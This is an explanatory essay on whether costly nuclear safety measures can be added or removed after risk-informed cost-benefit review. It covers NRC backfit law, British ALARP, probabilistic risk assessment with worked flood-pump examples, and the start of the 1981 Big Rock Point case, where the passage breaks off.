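# Whether costly safety measures can be dropped after a risk-informed cost-benefit review

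## What a backfit is and the legal tests for adding or removing one

In American nuclear law, a *backfit* is a new or changed requirement that the regulator imposes on a nuclear power plant it has already licensed. Plants run for decades, and in that time engineers may learn, for example, that the river beside a plant floods higher than the old records suggested, or that a common type of valve sticks. The regulator must then decide whether to make the owner change a plant that met every safety requirement when it opened.

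Backfits can be very expensive, and engineers sometimes conclude that one would add little safety. Owners then ask to install something cheaper, or nothing, and support the request with an estimate of how much risk the backfit would remove. Railways have faced the same choice, and AI developers now face it with their own safeguards. Nuclear regulators have developed the most detailed law on it.

What the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can demand of an existing plant depends on the plant's *licensing basis*, the requirements and commitments on which its licence rests. These include the NRC's rules and orders, the terms of the licence and the owner's written promises to the NRC. The backfit rule is section 50.109 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.109). Its definition of backfitting, in eCFR's *Backfitting* (the government's online text, as of July 2026), covers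 changes to a plant's equipment and design and to the procedures and organisation needed to run it. A backfit can come from a new regulation or from NRC staff reading an old one in a new way. Congress's auditors at the GAO found disagreement over what counted as backfitting, and thought that the NRC needed a more precise definition and a designated official to approve each demand.

### The test for adding a requirement

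Suppose a plant stands on a river behind a flood wall, and a new study puts the worst credible flood two metres above the old estimate. The NRC's staff want the owner to add a second set of watertight pumps. Under the backfit rule, the staff must first decide which kind of backfit this is, because the NRC recognised three kinds in its 1990 guidance and only one has to pass a cost test.

If the owner promised the NRC that it would install those pumps and never did, the plant is out of compliance. The NRC can order the owner to comply without a cost-benefit analysis. It only has to document its objectives and its reasons for treating this as a compliance issue.

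The new study may also show that the plant is too dangerous even though it matches its licensing basis exactly. The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to ensure *adequate protection* of public health and safety, which is the level of safety that American nuclear law requires regardless of cost. If the plant falls short of that level without the pumps, the NRC must order them under paragraph (a)(5) of the rule. Cost is also irrelevant if the study leads the NRC to decide that the level it used to regard as adequate was too low. When the danger is urgent, the NRC can issue the order first and write its evaluation afterwards.

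The remaining case is the ordinary backfit, where the plant complies and already gives adequate protection, and the pumps would make it safer still. Before the NRC can order them, it must find that they would bring a substantial increase in overall protection, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs at that particular plant. A cheap change with a tiny benefit fails the first test even if the benefit exceeds the cost, and a large improvement can still fail the second because it costs too much.

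The staff support both findings with a written analysis, for which the rule lists nine factors. Staff consider the change in the risk of an accidental release, the radiation dose to workers, and the cost of installing and running the equipment, including plant downtime. They also consider whether the extra equipment would affect safety by making the plant more complicated to operate, whether the plant's age or design makes the change less relevant there, and how much of the NRC's time it would take. They can add any other relevant information. The NRC's Executive Director for Operations, or someone he designates, has to approve the analysis.

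Cost can also matter when an owner proposes to substitute a cheaper measure. If more than one method would achieve compliance or adequate protection, the owner may ordinarily choose the one that suits it best. If the NRC has to prescribe a method, it may consider cost in choosing one, provided that the method still achieves compliance or adequate protection. So even where cost is otherwise irrelevant, an owner that must keep flood water away from its pumps can propose a cheaper barrier, but it cannot argue that keeping the water out is not worth the money.

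### How the courts kept cost out of adequate protection

The first backfit rule, of 1970, had no cost test in its text and allowed a backfit that gave substantial additional protection required for public health and safety. By the end of the 1970s the rule had critics on both sides, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., later summarized their complaints in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania complained that the rule had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the chairman of the NRC's regulatory reform task force said that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and in some instances might have made plants less safe. The NRC rewrote the rule that year to require that a backfit's benefits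 justify its costs.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy organisation, argued in court that the Atomic Energy Act forbade the NRC from considering cost in any backfit decision. The judges rejected that argument but struck down the rule on a narrower ground that still governs backfits.

The judges read the Act as having two tiers. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection and does not mention cost. Section 161 allows the NRC, but does not oblige it, to go further and minimise danger to life or property. Because the NRC need not use this second power, the judges reasoned, it may use cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to do so. Under the first tier, it may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection consists of, or when it applies that standard to a plant whose owner says it cannot afford to comply. The judges found support in the legislative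 history, which they found contained nothing to suggest that cost should count. They also relied on a 1973 decision in which the regulator had refused to balance risk against benefit because the public's need for electricity does not make a plant safer. The judges made clear, however, that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

The 1985 rule came close to fitting this scheme. It already exempted backfits needed to prevent "undue risk", the NRC's usual term for a lack of adequate protection, and the judges conceded that one could read it as lawful. But the NRC told the court that, although cost played no part in meeting the existing standard, it would play a part in setting a new one. In the invented plant's case, if the flood study made the NRC wonder whether every riverside plant needed more protection, the NRC would first ask whether the higher level was worth the expense. The judges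 held that this made cost central to the adequate-protection standard, and they vacated the whole rule. One of the three, Judge Williams, declined to join the long discussion of section 182(a) because, in his view, the parties had no dispute about that section. Two years later the same court treated the discussion as settled law.

In 1988 the NRC issued the rule in its current form. It kept the cost test for ordinary backfits, added an express exception for defining or redefining the adequate level of protection, and obliged the NRC always to require whatever is necessary for adequate protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, this time seeking objective criteria for deciding which safety measures belonged to which tier. The NRC had already said that no generally applicable definition of adequate protection existed or could exist, "at least not yet". The D.C. Circuit accepted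 that answer in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989) and let the NRC use technical judgement to decide case by case what the phrase meant.

That decision leaves a weakness in the scheme, because no formula settles whether a measure is necessary for adequate protection, and a great deal of money can depend on the answer. Commissioners who wanted to avoid a costly requirement could find that plants were already adequately safe and then apply the cost test openly, without ever admitting that cost had influenced their finding. The judges left complaints of that kind for lawsuits over particular decisions. The NRC presumes that a plant which complies with its regulations gives adequate protection, unless something such as new information overcomes the presumption. It expected that whether a plant complied would be "very often the only decision that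 need be made".

### The routes for removing a requirement

Suppose the owner installed the pumps and, ten years later, wants to remove them. The backfit rule is of little use here because its two findings apply to changes the NRC seeks to impose, not to changes an owner requests. The eCFR text defines backfitting as "modification of or addition to" a plant, and the rule has no equivalent test for removals, under which a requirement could be dropped only if the loss of protection were insubstantial and the saving justified it. The parallel rule for spent nuclear fuel storage does mention removal. Its definition, in CustomsMobile's *Backfitting*, a copy of the federal text, covers the "addition, elimination, or modification" of equipment. But its tests also concern what the NRC may require of a licensee, so they would not help an owner who wanted to eliminate something voluntarily.

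An owner has several other routes, and cost matters in only some of them. The quickest is 10 CFR 50.59, which lets the owner change the plant without asking the NRC first. Among other conditions, the change must cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of the accidents and equipment failures in the plant's safety analysis. The amount saved does not affect whether the change qualifies. The owner cannot use this route if the pumps appear in the technical specifications, which are the operating conditions that form part of the licence.

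The way an owner shows that an increase is minimal may soon change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed letting owners rely on quantitative risk results, in its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of changes that followed a presidential order of May 2025. The results would come from a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which uses the failure rates of equipment and people to calculate how often accident sequences occur and what harm each does. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the owner could use core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that badly damage the fuel, and a similar figure for large early releases of radioactivity. It would also have to consider safety margins and *defence in depth*, the practice of keeping several independent layers of protection so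 that no single failure or error of analysis is decisive. The NRC says the risk results would supplement the existing licensing basis, not replace it. But an owner with a favourable PRA could make some changes on its own that now need the NRC's prior approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that he was aiming for a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

If the pumps are in the licence, the owner applies for a licence amendment under a separate procedure in sections 50.90 to 50.92. The NRC judges an amendment by the same considerations as a first licence. It asks whether the plant would still satisfy the rules and adequately protect the public without the pumps, and it does not treat the owner's saving as a ground for approval.

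Opponents can also challenge an amendment. The Atomic Energy Act gives interested parties a right to a hearing beforehand, unless the NRC finds that the amendment involves no significant hazards. In 1986 a federal appeals court held that the NRC had broken its own regulations when it denied a prior hearing to opponents of larger spent-fuel pools at Diablo Canyon in California (summarised in Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 1987). National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes new hearing rules under which contested amendments will usually follow a 12-month schedule. The rules apply to proceedings noticed from 3 December 2026.

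Where the requirement comes from a regulation, the owner can ask for an exemption under 10 CFR 50.12, which does take cost into account. The owner must first show that the exemption would pose no undue risk to public health and safety. It must then show special circumstances. These include compliance costs far above what the NRC contemplated when it adopted the regulation, or far above what other owners in the same position have had to pay. They also include cases where applying the regulation to the plant would not serve the regulation's purpose. This order follows the two tiers of the Act, since hardship helps an owner only once it has shown that the plant would be safe enough without the measure.

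A related provision, 10 CFR 50.55a(z), covers the engineering codes and standards that the NRC has written into its rules. An owner can propose an alternative to a code requirement by showing either that the alternative gives an acceptable level of quality and safety, or that the requirement causes hardship without a compensating increase in quality or safety. The second is a rough cost-benefit test. The NRC wants to extend this provision to every requirement in section 50.55a, and to let owners propose risk-informed alternatives to fixed acceptance criteria elsewhere in its rules without seeking exemptions. Nieh told reporters that exemptions were "inefficient" and "not predictable", according to Power Magazine. Some exemptions are already easier to obtain, because since 29 April 2026 the NRC has not had to prepare an environmental assessment for many exemptions and amendments, including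 some on fire protection, emergency planning and security, according to National Law Review's *NRC Amends and Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*.

Finally, the NRC can repeal the regulation for everyone. In December 2025 it proposed to do this for several rules it considered obsolete by giving them expiry dates, including a rule on aircraft impacts that Nuclear News' *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* (2025) singled out. Under the 1987 reasoning, the NRC can lawfully repeal a rule because of its cost if the rule went beyond adequate protection, but not if adequate protection depended on it.

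The test for adding a safety measure and the tests for removing one leave a gap between them. Suppose the pumps reduce risk by more than a minimal amount but less than a substantial one, at a plant that would give adequate protection without them. The NRC cannot impose the pumps as an ordinary backfit if the plant lacks them, however cheap they are, but an owner that already has them needs the NRC's approval to remove them, even if they are expensive to maintain. Two plants with the same risk can therefore have different equipment only because of their history. An owner that has the pumps will feel that it is paying for something the NRC could no longer demand, and that complaint has some merit. But the gap is also useful, because estimates of small risks are uncertain, and adding or dropping a requirement with each new estimate would have its own costs.

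### The British test: as low as reasonably practicable

Under British law, the operator of a hazardous plant must reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). This duty continues for as long as the plant runs, so a retrofit needs no special legal category. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, takes the meaning of the phrase from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The HSE notes that the courts have given little guidance since.

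Under the test in *Edwards*, the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner escapes the duty only by showing a *gross disproportion* between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The decision therefore starts with a presumption in favour of the safety measure, according to HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*. In an ordinary American backfit, by contrast, the regulator has to justify the measure. Under COMAH, the British regulations on major accident hazards, operators of the largest chemical sites must set out their case in a safety report, as HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* explains. Britain also has a counterpart to adequate protection. Above a certain level of risk, the operator must reduce the risk whatever the cost or stop the activity, save in exceptional circumstances.

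HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns gross disproportion into arithmetic. Let $C$ be the cost of a measure, $B$ the money value of the harm it prevents, and $D$ a disproportion factor greater than one. The operator may treat the measure as not worth doing only if

$$\frac{C}{B} > D.$$

With $D$ at 3, the operator has to install a measure that costs twice its benefit, even though ordinary economics would reject it. The HSE does not allow a cost-benefit analysis to be the sole argument in an ALARP decision or to undermine established standards and good practice.

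### Reverse ALARP

Operators have tried to apply this reasoning in reverse, arguing that they may remove an existing measure because keeping it costs too much for the risk it averts. Safety engineers call this argument *reverse ALARP*.

The flood pumps show what is wrong with the simplest version. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pumps prevent harm worth £100,000 a year and cost £200,000 a year to maintain, and that $D$ is 3. The operator correctly points out that removing the pumps would save twice the value of the added harm, but must still keep them because the ratio has to exceed 3.

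The result can differ for a plant that never had the pumps. Its operator would also have to buy and install them, at a cost equivalent to, say, another £300,000 a year. The ratio is then 5, and the operator can refuse. The results differ because the first operator has already paid for installation and cannot recover that money by removing the pumps. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for its hazardous installations division, makes a similar allowance for existing plants, where fitting a measure may not be reasonably practicable even though a new plant would need it. An operator who wants to remove a measure can misuse that concession by treating the plant as if it had never had the measure and asking whether it would be worth adding. HSE's instruction to judge every option against the same baseline should prevent this, if the baseline is the plant as it stands.

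In the same guidance, HSE gives its most direct answer to operators who cite savings as the reason for removing a measure. It writes that the legal duty rules out accepting "a less protected but significantly cheaper option". This sentence follows a statement that operators must implement every reasonably practicable option, so it more naturally means that savings cannot excuse an operator from a measure that passes that test. Read alone, it would forbid removing any measure that still did some good, however little and at whatever cost, which is hard to reconcile with a duty that ends when the cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit.

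On that reading, an operator can still make a reasonable case for removing a measure when the hazard has shrunk. If a new dam upstream cut the benefit of the pumps to £20,000 a year, their upkeep would cost ten times that benefit, far above the factor of 3. The operator would still need engineering evidence that the dam had reduced the hazard as much as the calculation assumed, and would have to show that good practice did not require the pumps anyway.

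## How a safety gain is calculated and set against its cost

A regulator that wants to order an ordinary backfit, or a British operator that wants to refuse a safety measure, has to know how much risk the measure would remove and what that reduction is worth in money. At nuclear plants, the risk figure usually comes from a PRA. The example of the riverside plant and its flood pumps, again with invented numbers, illustrates how engineers build a PRA.

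### From a flood to a radiation dose

A PRA begins with an *initiating event*, anything that pushes the plant out of normal operation, such as a burst pipe, a fire or an earthquake. In this example, it is a flood that comes over the wall about once in 500 years, a frequency of 0.002 a year. The plant has two pumps to keep the fuel cool. If both fail, the crew can try to connect a portable pump before the fuel overheats.

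Analysts draw the possible outcomes as an *event tree*. The tree branches wherever the outcome depends on whether something works, first at the two pumps and then at the crew's attempt with the portable pump. Each path is an accident sequence. To find how often a sequence happens, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the flood by the probability of each failure along the path.

The probability that both pumps fail comes from a *fault tree*, which runs backwards from a failure to its causes. Suppose that during such a flood water gets into a pump's motor one time in 20, and debris blocks its intake one time in 20. Either is enough to stop the pump, so the analyst adds the two and gets a failure probability of about 1 in 10. The plant loses its installed cooling only if both pumps fail, so the analyst multiplies 1 in 10 by 1 in 10 and gets 1 in 100. If a crew on a flooded site fails to connect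 the portable pump half the time, the frequency of the whole sequence is

$$0.002 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00001 \text{ per year},$$

or once in 100,000 years.

A real PRA contains many sequences, and the plant's CDF is the sum of the frequencies of those that end in core damage. In the NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis*, guidance for the agency's own analysts, calculating the CDF is Level 1 of three. At Level 2 the analysts work out how often, and in what amounts, radioactive material would escape from the containment, the structure around the reactor. At Level 3 they estimate the radiation dose, illness, death, contaminated land and economic loss beyond the site. They multiply the frequency of each kind of release by its consequences and add up the results.

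Analysts express the public's dose in *person-rem*, the dose summed over everyone exposed. The rem is a unit of radiation dose. An American nuclear worker may receive at most 5 rem a year, according to the American Institute of Physics. If 10,000 people each receive 0.1 rem, the total is 1,000 person-rem.

The NRC's CDF estimates for 61 American reactors range from about 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 10,000 a year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. The invented flood sequence would therefore make up about a fifth of the total at an average plant. Comparisons between real plants are rough because only some of the PRAs behind these estimates covered earthquakes, high winds and other external hazards.

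### What a dose and a death are worth

The NRC converts radiation dose into money by multiplying two numbers. One is the *value of a statistical life*, which it sets at $9.0 million. It represents what people would pay for a small reduction in risk, and the NRC does not present it as the worth of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $90 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death.

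The other number is the risk of a fatal cancer, 5.8 deaths for every 10,000 person-rem, which the NRC takes from the Environmental Protection Agency. Multiplying the two numbers gives $5,220, which the NRC rounds to $5,200 per person-rem, in 2014 dollars. The calculation assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, with no safe threshold, so tiny doses to a large population can account for much of the calculated harm.

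The value has risen slowly. In 1975 the NRC adopted $1,000 as an interim figure, after finding published estimates from $10 to $980 and no consensus. Until 1995 the $1,000 covered every consequence outside the plant, including property damage, and analysts did not discount it. The NRC then raised the figure to $2,000, limited it to health effects and began to discount it. The current value dates from February 2022 and excludes nonfatal cancers, for which the NRC has developed a separate method. It was still in use in July 2026, when the NRC proposed new rules on radiation protection. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the guidance for those rules will give $5,200 as an example of a reasonable price for avoiding one person-rem.

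British analysts put a monetary value directly on preventing a death. HSE's cost-benefit checklist gave this *value of preventing a fatality* as about £1.3 million at 2003 prices, and twice that for a death from cancer. Analysts have to update the figure to current prices before using it.

HSE has never fixed a single disproportion factor. Its nuclear inspectors have started from the figures HSE gave to the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The American backfit test has no such multiplier, so analysts who want to allow for uncertainty must do so in the benefit estimate or argue for it separately.

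### A worked example

Suppose the NRC's staff want the owner to install a second set of pumps on higher ground, with a separate intake, at a cost of $15 million. The new pumps would prevent nearly all the core damage in the flood sequence, cutting the plant's CDF by 1 in 100,000 a year. The plant has 30 years left to run. An accident would expose the public to 1 million person-rem and cause $10 billion in other losses.

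Write $\Delta F$ for the reduction in CDF, $T$ for the years left and $H$ for the harm done by one accident, in money. The dose is worth 1 million × $5,200, or $5.2 billion, so $H$ is $15.2 billion. The benefit is

$$B = \Delta F \times T \times H = 0.00001 \times 30 \times \$15.2\text{ billion} = \$4.56\text{ million}.$$

Of this, $1.56 million comes from the dose avoided and $3 million from the other losses. The pumps cost more than three times what they are worth, so they fail the test. The owner offers instead to build a $2 million barrier around the existing pumps, which would achieve 60% of the reduction. The barrier passes because that benefit is worth $2.74 million, more than the barrier costs.

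The $4.56 million benefit is an average. Over 30 years the flood sequence has about a 3 in 10,000 chance of costing $15.2 billion, and otherwise it costs nothing. No single owner will ever lose the average amount, which is one reason why owners find such spending hard to accept and why operating experience at one plant can hardly ever prove the estimate wrong.

The calculated benefit also depends heavily on where the plant is. The same reduction in CDF is worth much less at a small reactor with few people living nearby, such as Big Rock Point in Michigan, because an accident there would do less harm.

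So far the example has treated a dollar of harm avoided in 30 years as equal to a dollar spent today. Analysts normally discount later benefits. At a yearly rate $r$, the benefit becomes

$$B = \Delta F \times H \times \frac{1-(1+r)^{-T}}{r}.$$

The NRC has recently analysed new rules at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The table gives the net benefit of each option, in millions of dollars, at those rates and without discounting. The first set of figures uses the PRA's estimate of the reduction in CDF, and the second assumes the true reduction is ten times as large.

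| Option | No discounting | 3% a year | 7% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Second set of pumps, PRA estimate | −10.4 | −12.0 | −13.1 |
| Barrier, PRA estimate | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 |
| Second set of pumps, ten times the reduction | +30.6 | +14.8 | +3.9 |
| Barrier, ten times the reduction | +25.4 | +15.9 | +9.3 |

The barrier is not worth its cost at any discount rate above about 2%. An omission from the PRA can matter much more than the discount rate. If the true risk reduction is ten times the estimate, both options are worth their cost at every rate, and without discounting the expensive pumps become the better choice, with a net benefit about $5 million higher than the barrier's.

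At a rate of 3% or 7%, the barrier remains the better option only if it still delivers 60% of the larger reduction. That is doubtful, because a barrier keeps water off the motors but does nothing about debris in the intakes. If the PRA had underestimated the debris, the barrier would be worth no more than before, and the second set of pumps would be the better option at every rate in the table. When an owner proposes a cheaper substitute, a reviewer therefore needs to check whether it would also work against failures that the PRA has missed or underestimated.

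The British test can lead to a different decision from the same figures. Without discounting, the second set of pumps costs 3.3 times its benefit. A disproportion factor of 3 would barely allow the operator to refuse the pumps, but the factor of 10 for high public risks would require the operator to install them.

### Limits on changes that raise risk

A different calculation applies when an owner wants to remove or weaken a safety measure. The NRC describes it in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually called Regulatory Guide 1.174. This revision was still the latest in February 2026, according to the NRC's list of such guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. Owners may use another method if they can justify the result.

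The guide has five principles. The change must meet the regulations, unless the owner also requests an exemption. It must be consistent with defence in depth. It must keep sufficient safety margins. Any increase in risk must be small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals, under which a nuclear plant should add no more than about 0.1% to the other risks the public faces. Finally, the owner must monitor the effects of the change.

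The NRC uses two measures for the fourth principle, CDF and the *large early release frequency*. The latter is the frequency of accidents that release radioactivity before emergency measures such as evacuation can take effect, so that people nearby might die within a short time. A change has to satisfy the limits on both.

| Increase in CDF, per reactor-year | Increase in large early releases, per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
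|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Less than 1 in 10,000,000 | Considers it, normally without requiring the plant's total risk |
| From there to 1 in 100,000 | From there to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it only if total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early releases are below 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1,000,000 | Does not normally consider it |

Suppose the owner had installed the second set of pumps and now wanted to remove it. CDF would rise by 1 in 100,000 a year, which is the upper limit. If the owner replaced the pumps with the barrier, CDF would rise by only 4 in a million a year, because the plant would lose only 40% of the pumps' effect. The NRC would consider that request if the plant's total CDF were below 1 in 10,000 a year. The NRC describes these limits as deliberately imprecise, and it reviews a request more closely as the figures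 approach them.

These limits do not depend on how much money a change would save. An owner that would save $50 million a year faces the same ceiling as one that would save $50,000. The NRC does expect the benefits of a change to be "commensurate with" the added risk, and it lets the owner count lower spending among those benefits. But it does not specify how much saving would justify a given increase in risk.

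The NRC considered a more generous policy that would have applied the backfit test in reverse. Owners could have dropped any measure that was unnecessary for adequate protection and either did little to reduce risk or cost more than its benefit justified. The NRC rejected the idea because PRAs are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. It concluded that plants should run at "a prudent margin above adequate protection", so that a newly discovered problem would be less likely to leave a plant below the legal minimum.

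Owners might avoid the limits by dividing a large change into small ones. Ten changes that each raised CDF by 9 in 10 million would all fall in the lowest band but would together raise it by nearly 1 in 100,000. The NRC therefore tracks cumulative effects. It also lets owners combine several changes in one request, so that an improvement offsets a loss elsewhere, but it restricts these trades. An owner may not make a fairly likely accident more dangerous and compensate with better protection against a rare earthquake.

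Defence in depth can stop a change even when the calculations support it. The NRC distinguishes four layers: a robust design that avoids trouble, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds in radioactivity, and measures such as evacuation that protect the public from a release. It seeks a reasonable balance among them. It also prefers equipment to procedures, so an owner that proposed to remove the fixed pumps and give its crew extra training with the portable one would have to show that it was not relying too heavily on the crew.

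### Where the calculation can go wrong

The fault tree for the flood pumps contains a serious mistake. It multiplies 1 in 10 by 1 in 10, which is correct only if the two pumps fail independently, but they stand in the same flood and draw water from the same river. If whatever disables one pump always disables the other, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10, and the frequency of core damage from the flood is 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the first estimate. Engineers call failures with a shared cause *common-cause failures*, and accounting for them is enough alone to produce the lower half of the table of net benefits.

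Analysts have known about the problem for decades. A competent PRA includes an allowance for shared causes, and the NRC maintains methods for collecting and classifying data on such failures. Failures of redundant equipment are usually partly dependent, but the NRC lists common-cause failure among the subjects on which experts disagree about the right model. An owner's best argument that a further safeguard would add little is that it already has redundant equipment, and the strength of that argument depends on the evidence that the equipment will not all fail together.

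A related error can arise even when the pumps fail independently. Suppose engineers do not know whether pumps of this type fail 2 times in 100 or 18 times in 100, and think the two rates equally likely. Both pumps are of the same type, so they share whichever rate is correct, and the chance of losing both is the average of the two squared rates, or 1.64 in 100. Squaring the average rate of 10 in 100 instead gives 1 in 100, which is too low. The NRC expects analysts to carry such uncertainty through the whole calculation, or to show that it makes no difference.

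Uncertainty about failure rates is the easiest kind to handle. Analysts give each rate a range of possible values and run the calculation many times to get a range for core damage frequency (CDF). The NRC compares the mean of that range with its limits. A few very high values raise the mean, so it gives some weight to bad possibilities that the median would miss. But the range covers only the uncertainty included in the model, so a narrow range can be falsely reassuring if the model is wrong.

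Human error is harder to model. In the flood sequence the crew fails half the time. If the owner persuaded the NRC that better training would cut this to one time in ten, the calculated risk would fall by four-fifths with no change to the equipment. Operators can also make an accident worse by acting on wrong instrument readings. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while control-room instruments showed it closed, and the operators' mistaken responses let the core overheat. The NRC mainly addresses uncertainty about human error by having the owner repeat the calculation with other reasonable assumptions and show that the result stays within the limits. This works well for known uncertainties, such as how quickly a crew can connect a pump, but less well for mistakes nobody has anticipated.

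Missing accident sequences are the most serious weakness, because nobody can estimate a range for a risk that is not in the model. The NRC acknowledges that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to determine how much they add to the total risk. Many PRAs treat external hazards and shutdown periods less thoroughly than equipment failures at full power, but analysts can extend them to cover these more fully. There is no accepted method for modelling some other risks, such as the effect of a badly run organisation. A plant's owner can avoid part of the problem by designing a change that does not affect the risks that the PRA leaves out. For the rest, the NRC relies on defence in depth.

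Critics worry that the numbers draw attention away from whatever the calculation leaves out. In *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, Kee and Johnson (2016) largely agree with the philosophers Neelke Doorn and Sven Ove Hansson, who warn of a "one-sided focus on those dangers that can be assigned meaningful probabilities". Doorn and Hansson still regard PRA as indispensable for setting priorities, and think it should complement traditional safety factors.

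Their distinction between setting priorities and giving final answers matters for backfits. If a PRA understates every risk at a plant by the same factor, it still ranks the risks correctly, and the owner learns which one to reduce first. But comparing a safety gain with a $15 million price requires the actual frequency, so the same error would distort the comparison.

Errors can also exaggerate risk. Kee and Johnson report an industry consensus that the fire PRAs many American plants have built substantially overestimate the danger. They partly blame pessimistic assumptions about how often fires start and how far they spread. The criticism is plausible, although Kee and Johnson write from experience on the industry's side, and plants that paid millions of dollars for these studies have reason to complain. An inflated estimate could lead a regulator to order a backfit that was not worth its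 cost.

A plant's calculated risk can also change without any change at the plant. Abolhelm, Pence and colleagues point out in *Toward Demonstrating the Monetary Value of Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that a lower figure may come from a different modelling method. If an owner presents a new PRA that halves the value of a disputed safeguard, the owner should therefore be able to identify the new data or physical change responsible.

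### What plants gained from using PRA

Core damage is so rare that researchers cannot check a PRA by counting accidents, but they can count smaller failures. Christian Blanco, Felipe Caro and Charles Corbett did this in a 2019 paper in *Risk Analysis*, which the UCLA Anderson Review's *What Delivers a 20-to-1 ROI in the Energy Business?* summarises. They analysed more than 25,000 reports of safety-related events, such as automatic shutdowns and failed components, at American nuclear plants from 1985 to 1998. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants to look systematically for their vulnerabilities, and owners adopted PRA as the best way to do it.

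The average number of events a month fell by 12% after plants adopted PRA, and by 27% at plants that had started before the requirement. Blanco and his colleagues suggest that the benefits may take years to appear, or that late adopters had already copied the early adopters' improvements. It is also possible that the owners who volunteered were better managers and would have improved without PRA.

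Repeated failures, such as the same piece of equipment breaking down again, fell from 4.5% of monthly events to 1.8%. The UCLA Anderson Review attributes most of the total decline in events to this drop, but its percentages do not support that. If monthly events fell from 100 to 88, repeated failures would have fallen from 4.5 to about 1.6, and that drop would account for only about a quarter of the total decline.

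The researchers also estimated that production costs at plants using PRA fell by $20.6 million, while the assessment cost $329,000 to $988,000, all in 2001 dollars. Even at the highest cost, that is a return of about 20 to 1. This ratio may overstate the return because the assessment also has to be maintained. Kee and Johnson put the cost of maintaining one at about $1 million a year for a site with two reactors, and more for a plant that adds fire or earthquake studies. They also doubt that owners have much financial incentive to do more than the law requires.

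The event data reasonably support using PRA to find faults. An owner who builds a fault tree for the flood pumps may notice that the same debris clogs both intakes, and fix them, even if the calculated frequency is inaccurate. But dropping a safeguard because its calculated benefit is too small depends on that frequency being roughly right, and a 12% fall in minor events is little evidence of that.

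## Big Rock Point, 1981: a small reactor contests the changes required after Three Mile Island

In 1981 Consumers Power asked the NRC to use a PRA to decide which new safety requirements Big Rock Point, its small reactor in northern Michigan, should have to meet. The plant had begun operating in September 1962, according to the NRC. It produced 240 megawatts of heat and at most 75 megawatts of electricity, so the company had little output over which to spread the cost of a modification.

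After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC gave plant owners a list of improvements, NUREG-0737. It included radiation shielding, equipment for sampling after an accident, instruments to detect inadequate cooling of the core, and better emergency facilities. Consumers Power, which owned Big Rock Point, also faced a fire protection rule and a review of how far older plants fell short of current standards.

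In March 1981 the company told the NRC's staff that capital spending at the plant exceeded $6 million a year. The company's own analysis showed that the plant could break even only if this spending was between $1 million and $4 million a year, depending on how long the plant kept running. The company said it could not spend large sums on changes that improved safety little or not at all, according to the NRC's *Summary of Meetings with Consumers Power Company* (1981). A letter from the NRC shows that the company had already asked to delay some modifications for a year until it finished a risk study.

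At the March meetings Frederick Buckman of Consumers Power presented the results of that study. *Big Rock Point PRA Executive Summary* (Buckman 1981) set out the company's plan. The company would submit the PRA on 31 March, together with a case for deferring certain requirements. It wanted the NRC to give "provisional acceptance", which meant postponing those requirements while the NRC reviewed the PRA. In return the company would begin designing the modifications that the PRA recommended. It would finish installing them only after the review, and only if the NRC accepted PRA as a basis for future decisions about the plant.

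The company called some of the PRA's modifications highly cost-effective and said that together they would cut the plant's CDF by a factor of 15 to 20. This made its proposal awkward, because it could have installed them without any concession from the NRC.

### A high chance of core damage and a low risk to the public

The PRA put the plant's total CDF at 9.75 in 10,000 a year, or about 1 in 1,000. That is roughly 20 times the average of the NRC's later estimates for American reactors. More than half of the total came from accidents in which a safety valve stuck open (2.9 in 10,000) and from fires (2.3 in 10,000). Breaks in the steam line inside the containment added 1.1 in 10,000, and leaks of reactor water through connected piping systems added 0.9.

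The analysts used ten years of the plant's own records. The emergency diesel generator, for example, had failed to start in 12 of 669 attempts, and the turbine bypass valve had failed to open in 4 of 28. These records describe the plant better than an industry average would, although 28 attempts are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. The upper 95% limit on CDF was about 1.5 in 100 a year, 15 times the mean. When the analysts changed their assumptions about the spread of possible failure rates, the limit ranged from about 0.7 to 5.3 in 100 a year.

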